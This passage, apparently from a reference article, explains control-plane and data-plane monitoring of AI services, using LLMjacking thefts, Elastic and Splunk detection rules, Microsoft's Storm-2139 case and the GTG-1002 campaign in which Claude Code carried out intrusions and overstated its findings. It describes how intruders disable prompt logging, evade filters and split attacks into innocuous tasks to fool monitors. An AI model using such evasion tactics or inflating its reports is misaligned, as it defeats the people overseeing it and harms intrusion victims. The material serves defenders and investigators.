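# Control plane versus data plane monitoring for AI misuse

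## What the control plane and the data plane are in an AI service

Engineers divide most large computer services into a control plane and a data plane. People or programs configure the service through the control plane, where they issue keys, grant permissions, set filters and choose what to log. The data plane does the service's main work. In an AI service, it takes in prompts, returns outputs and, where the model acts as an agent, runs commands and other programs for the user. Both planes produce records, and a company that wants to catch misuse of its models has to decide which to keep and which to read. Configuration records are short and rarely private, but they don't show what anyone asked the model to do. Those requests appear in the conversation records, along with everything else customers typed, some of which may be private.

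The terms come from routers, which pass traffic between networks. *Control planes and data planes*, from Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), explains that a router's data plane moves packets (small parcels of data) according to rules that its control plane creates and distributes. Anyone who can rewrite the rules can divert traffic without opening a packet. AWS uses the same terms for its own services. Launching a virtual machine or creating a storage bucket is a control-plane action. The running machine belongs to the data plane, as does putting files into the bucket or getting them out. AWS also counts a command that only describes a resource's settings as a control-plane action, even though it changes nothing.

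*On building scalable control planes*, by the AWS engineer van der Merwe (2026), compares the control plane to a thermostat. It keeps measuring the state of the service, compares that with the state someone asked for, and corrects the difference. The team that ran Amazon's virtual machines often repeated the rule that machines already running must keep running, whatever happens to the control plane. That independence is good engineering, but it limits what control plane monitoring can detect. A company can set up a model in January, and the model can answer millions of requests by June without a new entry in the configuration record.

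Rules set in the control plane may also not apply to the data plane. Microsoft's *Azure control plane and data plane* gives the example of a lock in Azure, the company's cloud service, that prevents users from deleting a database. The same users can still delete the data inside it with queries.

### The two planes of a deployed model

For a model in service, the division looks roughly like this:

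| Part of the service | Control plane | Data plane |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Creating a key; widening a user's permissions | Sending a request with the key |
| Model | Deploying, fine-tuning or deleting a model | Asking the model for an answer |
| System prompt (the operator's standing instructions) | Editing the stored text | The copy that travels to the model with each request |
| Content filter | Choosing categories and thresholds | The filter's verdict on one prompt |
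| Agent | Creating the agent and granting it tools | Its messages, tool calls and their results |
| Logging | Switching a log on or off | The prompts and responses that the log collects |

In real services, the boundary between the planes is less clear. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform audit logging information* lists several hundred operations of the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, Google's service for running models and agents, and sorts them by type of log. Deploying a model, starting a tuning job and creating a sandbox (an isolated environment in which an agent can run code) are administrative operations. Requesting a prediction and running code in the sandbox are data operations. Google classes writing to an agent's stored memories as administration but retrieving them as data access. Creating a collection of reference documents is also administrative, while uploading files to it is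 a data operation. A person who plants a misleading file among the documents a model consults therefore uses only the data plane, although the file may affect later answers much as an edited system prompt would.

Many companies keep system prompts in their own code, outside the cloud provider's settings. When someone edits one of these prompts, the provider's audit log (its record of who performed which operation, when and from where) has no entry for the change. The edit appears in the history of the company's code and, if anyone logs the text of requests, in the first request that contains the new wording.

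### Two log entries

Both entries below are invented. The fields on the right follow AWS's invocation log, which records full prompts and responses and is described in *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*.

| Field | Invented audit-log entry (control plane) | Invented invocation-log entry (data plane) |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 March 2026, 02:14:07 | 3 March 2026, 02:31:40 |
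| Identity | user/j.morris | role/helpdesk-app |
| Network address | 192.0.2.44 | (no such field) |
| Operation | UpdateContentFilter | Converse |
| Target | helpdesk-filter | example-model-1 |
| Content | Fraud category: threshold lowered from STRICT to LENIENT | Input: "Write a text message from a bank asking a customer to confirm a card number." Output: "We have paused your card. Reply with the card number to restore it." |

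The left-hand entry shows that someone using J. Morris's credentials weakened the fraud filter at 02:14, and from which address. It doesn't prove that the person was Morris, since a thief with the same credentials would leave the same entry. It doesn't show the motive, which could be harmless. For example, an engineer on a night shift may have loosened the filter because it was blocking a bank's genuine messages. The entry also doesn't show whether a harmful request followed.

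The right-hand entry contains the text itself but doesn't identify the person behind the request, because the recorded identity belongs to an application that may serve thousands of people. The text could be the start of a fraud or a bank's material for teaching staff to recognise one. The entry also doesn't show whether anybody sent the message or how the filter was set when the request arrived.

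Together, the two entries support a stronger suspicion, since the second event came seventeen minutes after the first and the lowered threshold would explain why the request got through. Timing alone is still weak evidence, so the investigator would want to run the prompt against the old setting and look for similar prompts from before 02:14. The control-plane entry does allow an earlier warning, since an alarm on it could have gone off before the model wrote anything.

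Software can raise that alarm. CloudTrail is AWS's audit log, and AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* describes a companion service, GuardDuty, that analyses it for suspicious activity once a customer enables it. One of the patterns it looks for is a user who logs in from a new location and removes guardrails, Amazon's name for content filters. (Bedrock is the AWS service through which customers run models from Anthropic and other developers.)

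### Request metadata

Request metadata, meaning the facts about a request other than its content, lies between the two entries. AWS publishes a sample CloudTrail entry for a call to an image model. It includes the user's name, the access key, the network address, the calling software, the model and the time, but not the prompt. A second sample, for a call with a streamed response, adds the number of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. It records 18,694 tokens in and 356 out, so the model received a long text and returned a short answer. Those counts could come from a lawyer summarising a contract or from someone searching stolen emails for passwords.

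Metadata is better evidence of how much a key is used and from where. A key that has made forty calls a day from one office and then makes thousands in a night from another country is worth following up, whatever the prompts were. Counting calls still takes care, because a streamed call leaves one CloudTrail entry when it starts and another when it finishes, and counting both doubles the reported use.

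Filter verdicts reveal more about content. In AWS's sample entry, two guardrails checked the same prompt. One found violence with high confidence, the other found an email address, and each blocked what it found. A reader of these verdicts learns the category without seeing the prompt. The entry lists both verdicts but doesn't identify which guardrail reached which. Microsoft automatically collects coarser data for Azure OpenAI, its service for running OpenAI's models. It counts the calls the filter detected as harmful, the calls the filter blocked and the "potentially abusive" users. An operator can split the harmful calls by category and severity. The published breakdowns don't include the account or the network address, so a sudden rise would show that something was wrong with a deployment but not who was behind it.

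Google Cloud records a caller's identity and their prompt in separate logs. *Enable Data Access audit logs* lists what each one contains. The audit log has the caller's identity and network address but no prompt, while the request-response log has the prompt and response but neither the identity nor the address. To learn who sent a particular prompt, an investigator needs both logs and has to match their entries. Even then, the recorded identity may not identify a person. If an application uses a standard Google Cloud key, the audit log lists all its requests under a single service account, whichever employee or program made them.

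### An agent's tool calls

A tool call is a model's request to run a command or use another program, and it can leave traces in both planes. Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to repair a failing deployment, and the agent gives itself wider permissions in the company's cloud account to do it. In the AI service, this is ordinary data-plane traffic. The transcript, which is the full record of the agent's run, contains the command and its result, along with the engineer's request and any reasoning the service kept. In the cloud account, the same command is a control-plane change, and the audit log records the time, operation and identity.

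The audit log shows that the change took effect, which an agent's own summary may get wrong. The transcript shows what the agent had been asked to do, which an investigator needs to know to judge whether the change exceeded its instructions. If the agent was working with the engineer's credentials, the audit log alone can't show which of them made the change, because the entry would look the same if the engineer had typed the command.

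Many tool calls do not change any configuration. An agent that deletes database rows, copies a file or sends an email acts only in the data plane of the system it is using. Unless that system logs these operations, the transcript may be the only record of them.

### What the large clouds log by default

| Service | Changes to configuration | Model calls, without their text | Text of prompts and responses |
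|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock, `bedrock-runtime` endpoint | On | On for most model calls, off for agents | Off; the customer can switch it on |
| Amazon Bedrock, `bedrock-mantle` endpoint | On | Off; the customer can switch it on | Outside Amazon's invocation log |
| Microsoft Azure OpenAI | Activity log on; detailed audit category off | Totals on, individual requests off | The customer must add a gateway |
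| Google Agent Platform | On, and customers can't switch it off | Off; the customer can switch it on | Off; the customer can switch on sampling |

In Amazon's two rows, the same kind of request changes category depending on the address that receives it. CloudTrail logs management events, which AWS equates with control-plane operations, by default. Data events, which AWS equates with data-plane operations, are often high in volume, and CloudTrail logs them only if the customer turns them on and pays extra. A model's answer clearly belongs to the data plane under AWS's general definition. Yet on the `bedrock-runtime` endpoint (an endpoint is a web address to which programs send requests), the usual commands for calling a model, `InvokeModel` and `Converse`, count as management events, so CloudTrail records them by default. Calls to agents on Bedrock and guardrail verdicts count as data events,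 so they go unrecorded unless the customer turns on logging for them.

AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail* classes all inference on the other endpoint as data events. A customer who moves an application there from `bedrock-runtime`, perhaps to use OpenAI's software, can lose the default record of model calls without changing any logging settings. Amazon's invocation log won't capture the text either, because it covers only `bedrock-runtime`. Amazon's "management" label is thus a poor guide to an event's plane, which depends on whether the operation configured the service or used it.

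The invocation log is off by default, even where it works. AWS classes the Bedrock operations that turn it on, change it or delete it as management events, so a person who turns it off leaves an entry in the audit log. So does a person who checks whether prompts are being recorded, as a thief naturally would. Google Cloud always records changes to configuration, but it puts reads of configuration in its Data Access logs, which are off by default. An intruder who looks at the configuration before changing anything therefore appears in AWS's logs by default, but may not appear in Google Cloud's.

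Microsoft's *Monitor Azure OpenAI* states that the activity log and the usage totals need no setup. The activity log covers operations performed on a resource from the outside, such as creating it. More detailed logs exist only briefly unless a customer chooses somewhere to store them. These include an audit category that covers deployments, configuration changes and access changes, so part of the control-plane record is also optional. Another category, RequestResponse, covers every request, with details such as status codes and response times. However, Microsoft's *Implement advanced monitoring for Azure OpenAI through a gateway* states that Azure OpenAI doesn't log inputs and outputs, and that its telemetry masks the last part of the caller's network address. To record prompts and responses, a customer has to route traffic through a gateway, a relay between the application and the model.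 Microsoft's *Log token usage, prompts, and completions for language model APIs* gives the steps, which include separate settings for prompts and for responses.

Google Cloud's *Log and share requests and responses* describes how Google can save samples of prompts and responses to a database table. A sample suits quality control better than investigation, because it may omit the relevant conversation. Google Cloud also notes that requests made with its "express mode" keys produce no Data Access audit log that the customer can see.

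These are all the customer's logs. The provider may also have its own records, and how long it keeps conversations is a separate dispute.

### Outsiders, insiders and misaligned agents

How useful each record is depends on who is misusing the service. Outsiders have no role in running the service, but some break in with stolen cloud keys, which often let them change its configuration. The audit log can record those changes. Other outsiders open an account, pay, and use the model for something its terms forbid. They can't lower filters or switch off logs, so the evidence of their misuse is in the content and pattern of their requests.

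An insider is an employee or contractor who uses legitimate access for a purpose the company didn't approve. Insiders are the natural target of control-plane monitoring because their power comes largely from being able to change how the service works. Their unauthorised changes are hard to tell from routine work because both produce log entries of the same form, which can be distinguished only by checking a separate record of approvals.

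A misaligned agent is an AI agent that pursues an aim, or uses means, that its operators did not authorise. Malice isn't required, so an agent that wipes a live database to clear an error message qualifies, as does one that conceals what it's doing. Agents can act at either level. They may also leave a chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts, which is a kind of evidence human wrongdoers rarely leave. How far that text can be trusted is a separate question. The groups also overlap, as when an outsider tricks a company's own agent into doing the damage.

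### Questions to put to a case

A review of any incident starts with what each record actually showed, not what it might have shown if someone had switched it on. The next question is which record showed the problem first, which depends on when each log delivered its entries as well as when the events took place. Microsoft advises customers to allow up to fifteen minutes for data to appear after they set up its detailed logs, and an agent can do a great deal in that time. Even an entry with an early timestamp gives no warning if nobody reads it until a customer complains.

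Monitoring can easily miss records. For example, AWS warns that detection rules written for its older event names don't catch traffic on `bedrock-mantle`. Forging a record is harder, but a record can still be wrong about who acted, because a thief's actions appear under the victim's name and callers fill in some fields. In Amazon's invocation log, AWS fills in every field except the optional tags, so a request tagged as coming from the billing team may have come from anywhere.

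The two kinds of record also differ in whose privacy they affect. Configuration entries mostly expose the staff who run the service, while invocation logs expose customers, nearly all of them innocent, because searching for one harmful prompt means searching everyone else's prompts too. Google Cloud's permissions partly reflect this difference. An employee with the basic log-viewing role can read the record of administrative changes but needs a further role to read Data Access logs in their default location, even though those logs don't contain the prompts.

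## Stolen cloud credentials used to run models

Thieves have long used stolen cloud credentials to send spam or mine cryptocurrency at the victim company's expense. Since 2024, many have instead used them to run AI models or to sell other people access to those models. The security company Sysdig described the practice in May 2024 and called it LLMjacking, after large language models (LLMs). Control-plane monitoring should work well against it, because thieves have to find out what the credentials allow before heavy use begins, and their checks leave entries in the audit log.

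In Sysdig's first case, the credentials came from a system running a vulnerable version of Laravel, a framework for building websites. The intruders used them to try Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon Bedrock. They also had a script that could test credentials against ten AI services, including those of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The script sent requests only to check what the credentials gave access to and how much use the account allowed, not to get useful output from the models.

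The researchers also found signs of a reverse proxy, a relay program that takes requests from many people and forwards them through a pool of accounts. The relay's customers never see the stolen keys. CloudTrail, AWS's audit log, records the victim's user name and the relay's network address, so the account's owner cannot tell from these fields who wrote a prompt. *Resource Hijacking*, an entry in AWS's catalogue of attacks, describes the same scheme, in which a thief sells access that is billed to the account holder.

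### What each step leaves in the logs

The Bedrock thefts that researchers have described mostly follow one order, although some thieves skip steps.

| Step | What the audit log shows | What only the invocation log shows |
|---|---|---|
| First use of the stolen key | User name, key, time, network address, calling software | Nothing yet |
| Check of which models are available | A request to list models, or trial calls that end in errors | Little, since the trial calls ask for nothing |
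| Enabling a model | A request for access and an acceptance of terms | Nothing |
| Query about prompt logging | A read of the logging configuration | Nothing |
| Deletion of prompt logging (some thieves) | The deletion, with its time and identity | The entries stop |
| Heavy use | The calls, with their times and the model used | The text of prompts and responses |

Sysdig published an audit-log entry for one of the trial calls, which failed with a validation error. A key without access would have produced a different error, so the intruder could tell that the key could reach the model and that the account had the model switched on. The account's owner can also use the entry to detect the intruder, and Sysdig supplied a rule that raises an alert whenever a Bedrock call fails this way. A bug in the owner's own software could presumably trigger the alert too.

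Sysdig's sample entry from the invocation log, by contrast, records a harmless request. It contains a prompt asking for a story about a young wizard and the first 300 tokens of that story, none of which would appear in the audit log.

Thieves most clearly change the service when they enable a model. Those in the first report used models that the victim had already enabled, but by September 2024 others were enabling models themselves, according to Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024). *When AI Gets Hijacked*, by the security company Permiso, describes how they did it. AWS asked customers to fill in a form with the organisation's name, its website and a reason for wanting the model. Thieves filled it in or reused the victim's earlier answers. The account owner can read the form afterwards, and one attacker often gave the same company website. Details like this can link thefts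 from different victims.

These requests make a good alarm because a company's routine work should seldom trigger it, and nobody has to read a prompt. Permiso points out that several of the operations are meant for AWS's web console, where employees log in. Programs typically use long-lived access keys, which belong to users, and these keys should hardly ever be used for such operations.

Thieves can check whether an account records prompts without changing anything in it, but the result affects what evidence will exist later. Both companies found that the most popular relay program, by default, doesn't use keys from accounts that record prompts. Turning on the invocation log may therefore drive some thieves away. It also biases what researchers know, because the prompts they collect come from thieves who didn't check for logging or didn't care, and more careful thieves may be using the models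 for something else.

Some thieves delete the logging configuration rather than leave. The text of later prompts and responses is then lost, but Sysdig notes that CloudTrail keeps recording, so the owner can still see that someone called a model and which one. Sysdig also found thieves using `Converse`, a new AWS command for conversations, within thirty days of its introduction. CloudTrail recorded those calls under the new name, so a rule that searched only for the older `InvokeModel` missed them.

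### The bills

Sysdig's first estimate of the cost, $46,080 a day, was a worst case. It assumed that a thief used Claude 2 in four AWS regions (the separate locations from which AWS runs its services), at the limit then allowed in each, 500,000 tokens a minute. At an average price of $0.016 per thousand tokens, that comes to $8 a minute, or $11,520 a day, per region. A thief using the full limit would also leave no allowance for the company's own applications.

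Four months later, Sysdig put the possible cost at more than $100,000 a day for an account with Claude 3 Opus, a more expensive model. Its monitoring had recorded hundreds of requests to Bedrock a day until July 2024, when there were two large spikes. Of more than 85,000 requests in total, 61,000 came within three hours on 11 July, or about 340 a minute, a jump that the audit log alone would show.

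Victims have since received bills as large as Sysdig calculated. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2 November 2026) draws on incidents handled by Mandiant, its incident-response business. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, reports that fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day in some of these cases. The victims were in North America, South America and Asia Pacific, and included banks and other financial firms, retailers, and technology and transport companies. David (2026), in *LLMjacking*, reports that the total reached $1 million at some victims before anyone cut off the access.

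The thieves' customers pay much less. David describes Jet Night, a service that offers unlimited use of AI models for about $60 a month and that Google believes runs on stolen keys. At that price, it would take nearly 1,700 monthly subscriptions to cover one day of use that costs $100,000. Thieves can offer these terms because they don't pay for the models, while an honest reseller would go out of business.

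Some companies first learn of a theft from their bill. In *Securing AI Workloads in AWS*, a text from the security vendor Tenable, Nuth (2026) therefore advises companies to connect spending alerts to their security alerts. Spending is a crude form of request metadata. Monitoring it doesn't expose prompts and has almost no effect on privacy, but it detects theft only when the thief uses much more than the owner does. If a company spends millions, the theft of a few hundred dollars' worth of usage might go unnoticed.

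Attackers can also gain access without a stolen key, through AI endpoints that their owners have left exposed to the internet. Techzine reports that bait systems run by the company Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day. The attackers were looking for such endpoints, and they too sold the access. If an exposed endpoint runs on a company's own server, there may be no cloud audit log of the requests, so any evidence would have to come from the server or the network around it.

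### Permiso's bait account

On 20 February 2024, Permiso first saw a client's Bedrock account misused through an exposed key, and several more cases followed. The thieves had nearly always found the key on GitHub. None of the affected clients had turned on the invocation log, so Permiso could see from the audit log that somebody was running models, but not what they were using them for.

In June 2024, its researchers set up their own AWS account with prompt logging on. On 25 June they put a working key in a file on GitHub, as careless engineers at the clients had done. Within minutes, strangers were trying the key on Bedrock and other services. Over the next six weeks, attempts came from twelve networks and used nine Bedrock operations, including the query about prompt logging.

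Heavy use began on 5 August, and in two days the account answered more than 75,000 calls, almost all of them sexual roleplay. Permiso concluded that somebody was running a chat service where visitors talked to invented characters, with prompts designed to get around the model's refusals. A small share of the conversations involved the sexual exploitation of children. Krebs on Security (2024) wrote that the sex-chat service picked up the key within minutes, but Permiso's timeline shows only the first attempts that day and heavy use six weeks later.

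AWS noticed the exposed key on the day it appeared, opened a support case and emailed Permiso with advice. Permiso left the key in place as bait. On 1 August, AWS found the key again and applied a quarantine policy, which restricts leaked keys. The policy didn't yet cover Bedrock, and four days later the roleplay service was sending thousands of calls through the account. AWS blocked the use about 35 hours after this surge began and about 42 days after the first malicious use of the key. On 2 October, it extended the quarantine policy to Bedrock's model calls.

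A real customer could therefore have stopped this theft on the first day without logging any prompts, because the key's presence on GitHub was enough warning. Permiso learned from the invocation log that the account had produced sexual material about children. With the audit log alone, an owner would have found a theft and a large bill, and would have had no reason to suspect such material. On 15 August, after reading the prompts, Permiso contacted AWS and Anthropic, and it later gave them both the full logs. Anthropic confirmed that it knew of the techniques for getting round its models' refusals and was working on fixes.

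The text also gave the investigators a lead on the culprit. Nearly all the calls had come from one network address in Moldova, but the address didn't help identify who was behind them. The investigators then searched for the characters' names and distinctive passages from the prompts. They found online communities that shared the same material, and a public roleplay site that offered almost every character they looked up. Permiso didn't identify the service and calls the link circumstantial, since anyone could have copied the characters from the site.

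One bait account with one heavy user can't show what thieves in general do with stolen models, but Sysdig's separate collection suggests a similar pattern. About 95% of the prompts it analysed were roleplay, mostly adult. English accounted for 80% of the prompts and Korean for 10%. The rest included a Russian student's university project on chatbots, which Sysdig took as evidence that people were using stolen accounts to get round the sanctions that restrict access from Russia. Both collections come from accounts with prompt logging on, so neither includes thieves who avoid such accounts.

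Permiso could easily justify reading every prompt in the bait account because the account had no legitimate users. It read the conversations of the chat service's visitors, who may not have known that the service ran on a stolen key. In a working company's account, the same log would have mixed the thief's traffic with prompts from employees and customers. An investigator could narrow the search by key and time, but only if the company had already been recording everyone's prompts.

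### Published detection rules

Elastic and Splunk, which sell software for searching logs, publish rules that companies can run on their CloudTrail records. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Logging Disabled or Modified* runs every five minutes and raises an alert when someone successfully deletes or overwrites the invocation log's configuration. Elastic rates the alert as high severity because one change in the control plane can stop every rule that depends on prompts from working.

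Overwriting a logging configuration can be as damaging as deleting it, because the new one may send the logged text to storage that the defenders don't watch. Elastic advises defenders to check who owns the new destination and to treat anything already sent there as exposed. The company then has a privacy breach as well as a gap in its evidence, because the intruder may now have the customers' prompts.

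The rule's false positives come from ordinary administration, such as moving the logs to new storage or changing the settings to meet a compliance requirement. Since the search doesn't compare the old configuration with the new one, it should also fire when an engineer turns on prompt logging for the first time. Elastic recommends checking each alert against the company's record of planned changes, which works less well where engineers change settings without recording their plans first.

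Splunk's *AWS Bedrock Delete Model Invocation Logging Configuration* detects only deletions, and it stays off until a customer enables it. It lists maintenance and administrators' removal of unused resources as possible causes of false alarms, and suggests exempting a list of administrators. The rule would then also miss deletions by a thief using one of those administrators' credentials. By default, it searches hourly for events between ten and seventy minutes old, so a deletion can go undetected for up to seventy minutes. At the rate Sysdig measured on 11 July 2024, a thief could send more than 23,000 requests in that time.

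Neither rule works for a company that never turned on the invocation log. Both search for a change to the logging configuration, and a thief who finds the log already off has no reason to make one. The company therefore can't conclude from the absence of an alert that the log was on.

*AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes an intrusion on 28 November 2025 in which a thief found AWS credentials in publicly readable storage and gained full administrative control of the account in eight minutes. The thief listed the available models, checked whether the account logged prompts and found that it didn't, then called nine models, including DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and several versions of Claude. Because prompt logging was already off, there was no deletion or overwriting for Elastic's rule to detect.

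The audit log held plenty of other evidence. The intruder had replaced the code of an existing program in the account, created new keys for four existing users, at least one of them an administrator, and added a user called "backdoor-admin". The intruder had also accepted a marketplace agreement, which was required to run some of the Claude models. Brucato and Clark add that calls to models nobody in the company uses are themselves a warning sign. The intruder worked under 19 identities and from constantly changing network addresses, so a defender could not link all the entries by identity or address. Because prompt logging was off, the victim's records could show which nine models the intruder had called, but not what the intruder used them for.

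A company can close this gap by checking the logging setting daily in every account and region instead of waiting for it to change. This would find logging that was never turned on. Nuth also recommends treating a query about the setting as a strong sign of attack. An alert on that query would have fired in November 2025, but it would probably also fire on harmless queries, since administrators and compliance tools have good reasons to look up the setting.

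Another rule, Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key*, also rated high severity, raises an alert when someone uses a long-lived key to list the available models and then successfully runs a model with the same key within fifteen minutes. The type of key matters because most working applications on Bedrock use roles, whose credentials expire after a short time. A long-lived key stays valid until somebody revokes it, so a copy left in a public file may still work months later.

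The typical false positive is an engineer trying out Bedrock. Someone with a new key will naturally list the models and then try one, and these two log entries look the same as a thief's. Elastic suggests checking whether the key belongs to a known developer, whether the network address fits, and how many calls followed the listing, since a burst is a stronger sign of theft than a single test. Moving developers to short-lived credentials would remove many of the false alarms and leave fewer keys worth stealing.

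The enumeration rule works whether or not the company logs prompts, because it needs only CloudTrail. It can miss thieves who test for access by calling a model without listing the models first, as some of those Permiso observed did. It also connects the two events by key, so it can miss an intruder who lists models with one identity and runs them with another. Whether it would have caught the November 2025 intruder depends on which of the 19 identities listed the models and which ran them. Elastic gives no false-positive rate for either rule, and the rate would differ between a company with two Bedrock administrators and one with hundreds of developers experimenting.

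### Storm-2139 and Azure's filters

Microsoft's lawsuit over a group it calls Storm-2139 concerns a similar trade in access to Azure OpenAI. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the company discovered in late July 2024 that someone was using customers' keys to generate prohibited content, then investigated and found that the keys were stolen. Permiso's clients had no record of prompts, so they could not have discovered their thefts from the content of the requests.

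Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024. In February 2025 it named four defendants, who it said were in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the group into creators who wrote the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, and users who made images with them. The providers sold access with instructions for producing nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities. According to the complaint, the group made thousands of harmful images with OpenAI's image model DALL-E. These are Microsoft's allegations in a civil case.

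Microsoft alleges that three of the users in the complaint gained access unlawfully with someone else's key, but says they don't appear to have generated anything that broke its terms. Monitoring only their prompts would therefore have turned up nothing to flag.

On Microsoft's account, the group defeated the filters request by request, in the data plane. According to the complaint, the group's software sent requests that imitated a legitimate customer's, tried to stop the service from rewriting the prompts, and reported which prompts the service had refused. Microsoft alleges that this helped the group find ways around the filters. Microsoft's public account also says the group "altered the capabilities of these services", and the complaint uses nearly the same phrase, adding only that the defendants did it "through technical means". That phrase could suggest that somebody turned down the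 filters in the victims' accounts, but the complaint does not allege that anyone edited a victim's filter settings.

The type of key stolen supports that reading. Microsoft explains in its complaint that Azure's API keys, the secret strings that programs send with their requests, are used for data-plane requests, while customers manage their resources through a separate control-plane interface. A stolen API key should therefore let a thief request images but not change the rules for the account's other users. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Microsoft also mentions other stolen authentication information without specifying everything it could give access to.

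A monitor watching for edits to filters would thus have missed the conduct that Microsoft describes. The useful evidence was in the requests, the responses and the use of the keys, though some of it was incomplete. The relay stood between the users and Azure, so Azure's records would not show a user's own network address. The group's system could also remove the information that Azure attaches to each image to identify the service that made it, which would make an image found online harder to trace. Microsoft alleges that the relay kept its own logs of text prompts and filtering results, so the sellers of stolen access had records of their buyers' requests.

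Customers can legitimately weaken Azure's filters, within limits. The complaint describes filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, each of which sorts material into four severity levels. Customers can set separate thresholds for prompts and responses. They can also choose to receive a response while the filter is still checking it, so any warning comes late. Only trusted customers approved by Microsoft can fully control the filters. A thief who took over an ordinary customer's account, with permission to change its settings, should therefore be able to loosen the filters only as far as that customer could.

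Such an edit is a control-plane change, so it should appear in Azure's optional audit category, and perhaps in the activity log, with the time and the identity that made it. These details may be lost if the customer hasn't arranged to store them. Microsoft separately decides whether to approve a customer for full control, and presumably keeps the record of that decision outside the customer's logs.

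Attackers who try to get past a filter one request at a time leave different evidence. Their failed attempts might cause a visible rise in refusals in the victim's usage totals. Successful attempts are harder to count this way, because the filter doesn't mark a prompt as harmful if the prompt fools it. Finding those requests requires another check of the content, such as the separate abuse monitoring that Microsoft runs on stored prompts and responses, or someone who recognises that the key has been stolen.

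## Espionage and model copying through ordinary accounts

Some outsiders misuse a model as ordinary paying customers, without stealing a key or weakening a filter. Spies used Anthropic's Claude models this way to break into other organisations' computers, and AI companies did so to collect Claude's answers and train their own models. Anthropic's published reports on both kinds of campaign mention no changes to permissions, filters or logging settings.

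### How the spies used Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious activity in Claude Code, its coding agent. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

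A human operator chose each target and entered it into software the group had built. The software divided the attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to separate Claude agents. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. According to Anthropic's shorter announcement under the same title, people stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each attack, for example to approve the use of stolen passwords or decide which data to take. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

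Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, so the group's operators disguised it by claiming to work for legitimate security firms that were testing defences. Companies do pay specialists to attack their systems as a test, and the steps are largely those of a genuine break-in. The group also divided the attack into jobs that each looked legitimate in isolation. For example, a request to check whether a password opens a database could come from the database's administrator. The group's software kept track of the attack and combined the results of different sessions, so a monitor that read only one job would have missed the job's purpose. Researchers have measured this weakness in a test of 17 monitors.

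The group did configure its own side of the operation. It used the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking models to other software, to connect Claude Code to programs for running remote commands, browsing websites and testing for weaknesses. Any customer can do the same. Most of the programs were standard open-source tools that honest security testers also use, so a list of the connected tools would have fitted the group's cover story.

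### How Anthropic noticed

Anthropic attributes the detection to the "sustained nature" of the attack, but doesn't specify which system flagged it or how long the group had been active by then. A monitor could detect two of the signs Anthropic describes from the times and token counts in the request metadata alone. At the peak, the group sent thousands of requests, often several a second, which is too fast for a person typing. Claude also received far more text than it produced, which Anthropic took as a sign that it was analysing stolen data rather than writing explanations for people.

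Both also fit harmless work. An agent that checks a large company's code for errors reads a lot, writes little and can work just as fast. Recognising espionage required knowing whose systems the agents were inside and what they were taking, and that information was in the session content.

The content was unusually detailed because Claude wrote running notes for the operators, listing the services it had found, the credentials it had collected and the progress of each attack. These notes would help an investigator reconstruct the plan that the group had divided up. But they aren't reliable on their own, because Claude frequently overstated its findings. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Investigators therefore needed to check each reported break-in against other evidence, such as the victim's logs.

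Claude had sorted through data from the victims' systems, so anyone reviewing the sessions could also see that data and intrude on the privacy of people who might never have used Claude. But reviewers could use the content, unlike times and token counts, to identify the organisations that needed a warning.

Over ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Its investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data. Because the bans were staggered, some of the group's accounts may have stayed active for part of that time, and Claude needed only hours for each stage of an attack. Anthropic has since improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and begun prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

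### Doubts about the published evidence

Many security researchers were unconvinced. According to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, Daniel Card called the announcement "a marketing stunt", and Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that attackers leave in a system. CyberScoop reported that Beaumont also criticised a lack of transparency. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a security consultant who also complained about the missing indicators and said the report gave no hint of how Anthropic had identified the group. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator who had raised the alarm that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning companies that want to shape the rules in their own favour.

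Much of the argument was about how autonomously Claude had acted. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* summarises the sceptics' view that the agents of the time could not carry out multi-step tasks without human input and did little that older hacking tools couldn't. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reports disagreement across the field. Claude's exact share of the work matters less for monitoring, because an attack in which it did half the work would have left the same kinds of evidence.

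The missing indicators are a more serious gap. Network addresses or file fingerprints would have let other companies search their own logs for the same group, and might have let outsiders test the attribution to China. China's foreign ministry replied that the country does not support hacking. Anthropic shared information, possibly including the indicators, with affected organisations, the authorities and industry partners, but everyone else has to rely on Anthropic's word.

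The day after publication, Anthropic corrected the peak rate in its announcement from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second. The original figure was too high by a factor of hundreds or more. Anthropic had used this metadata to argue that the attack was largely automated, and the argument still holds because several requests per second is faster than a person can work.

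### Copying models through thousands of accounts

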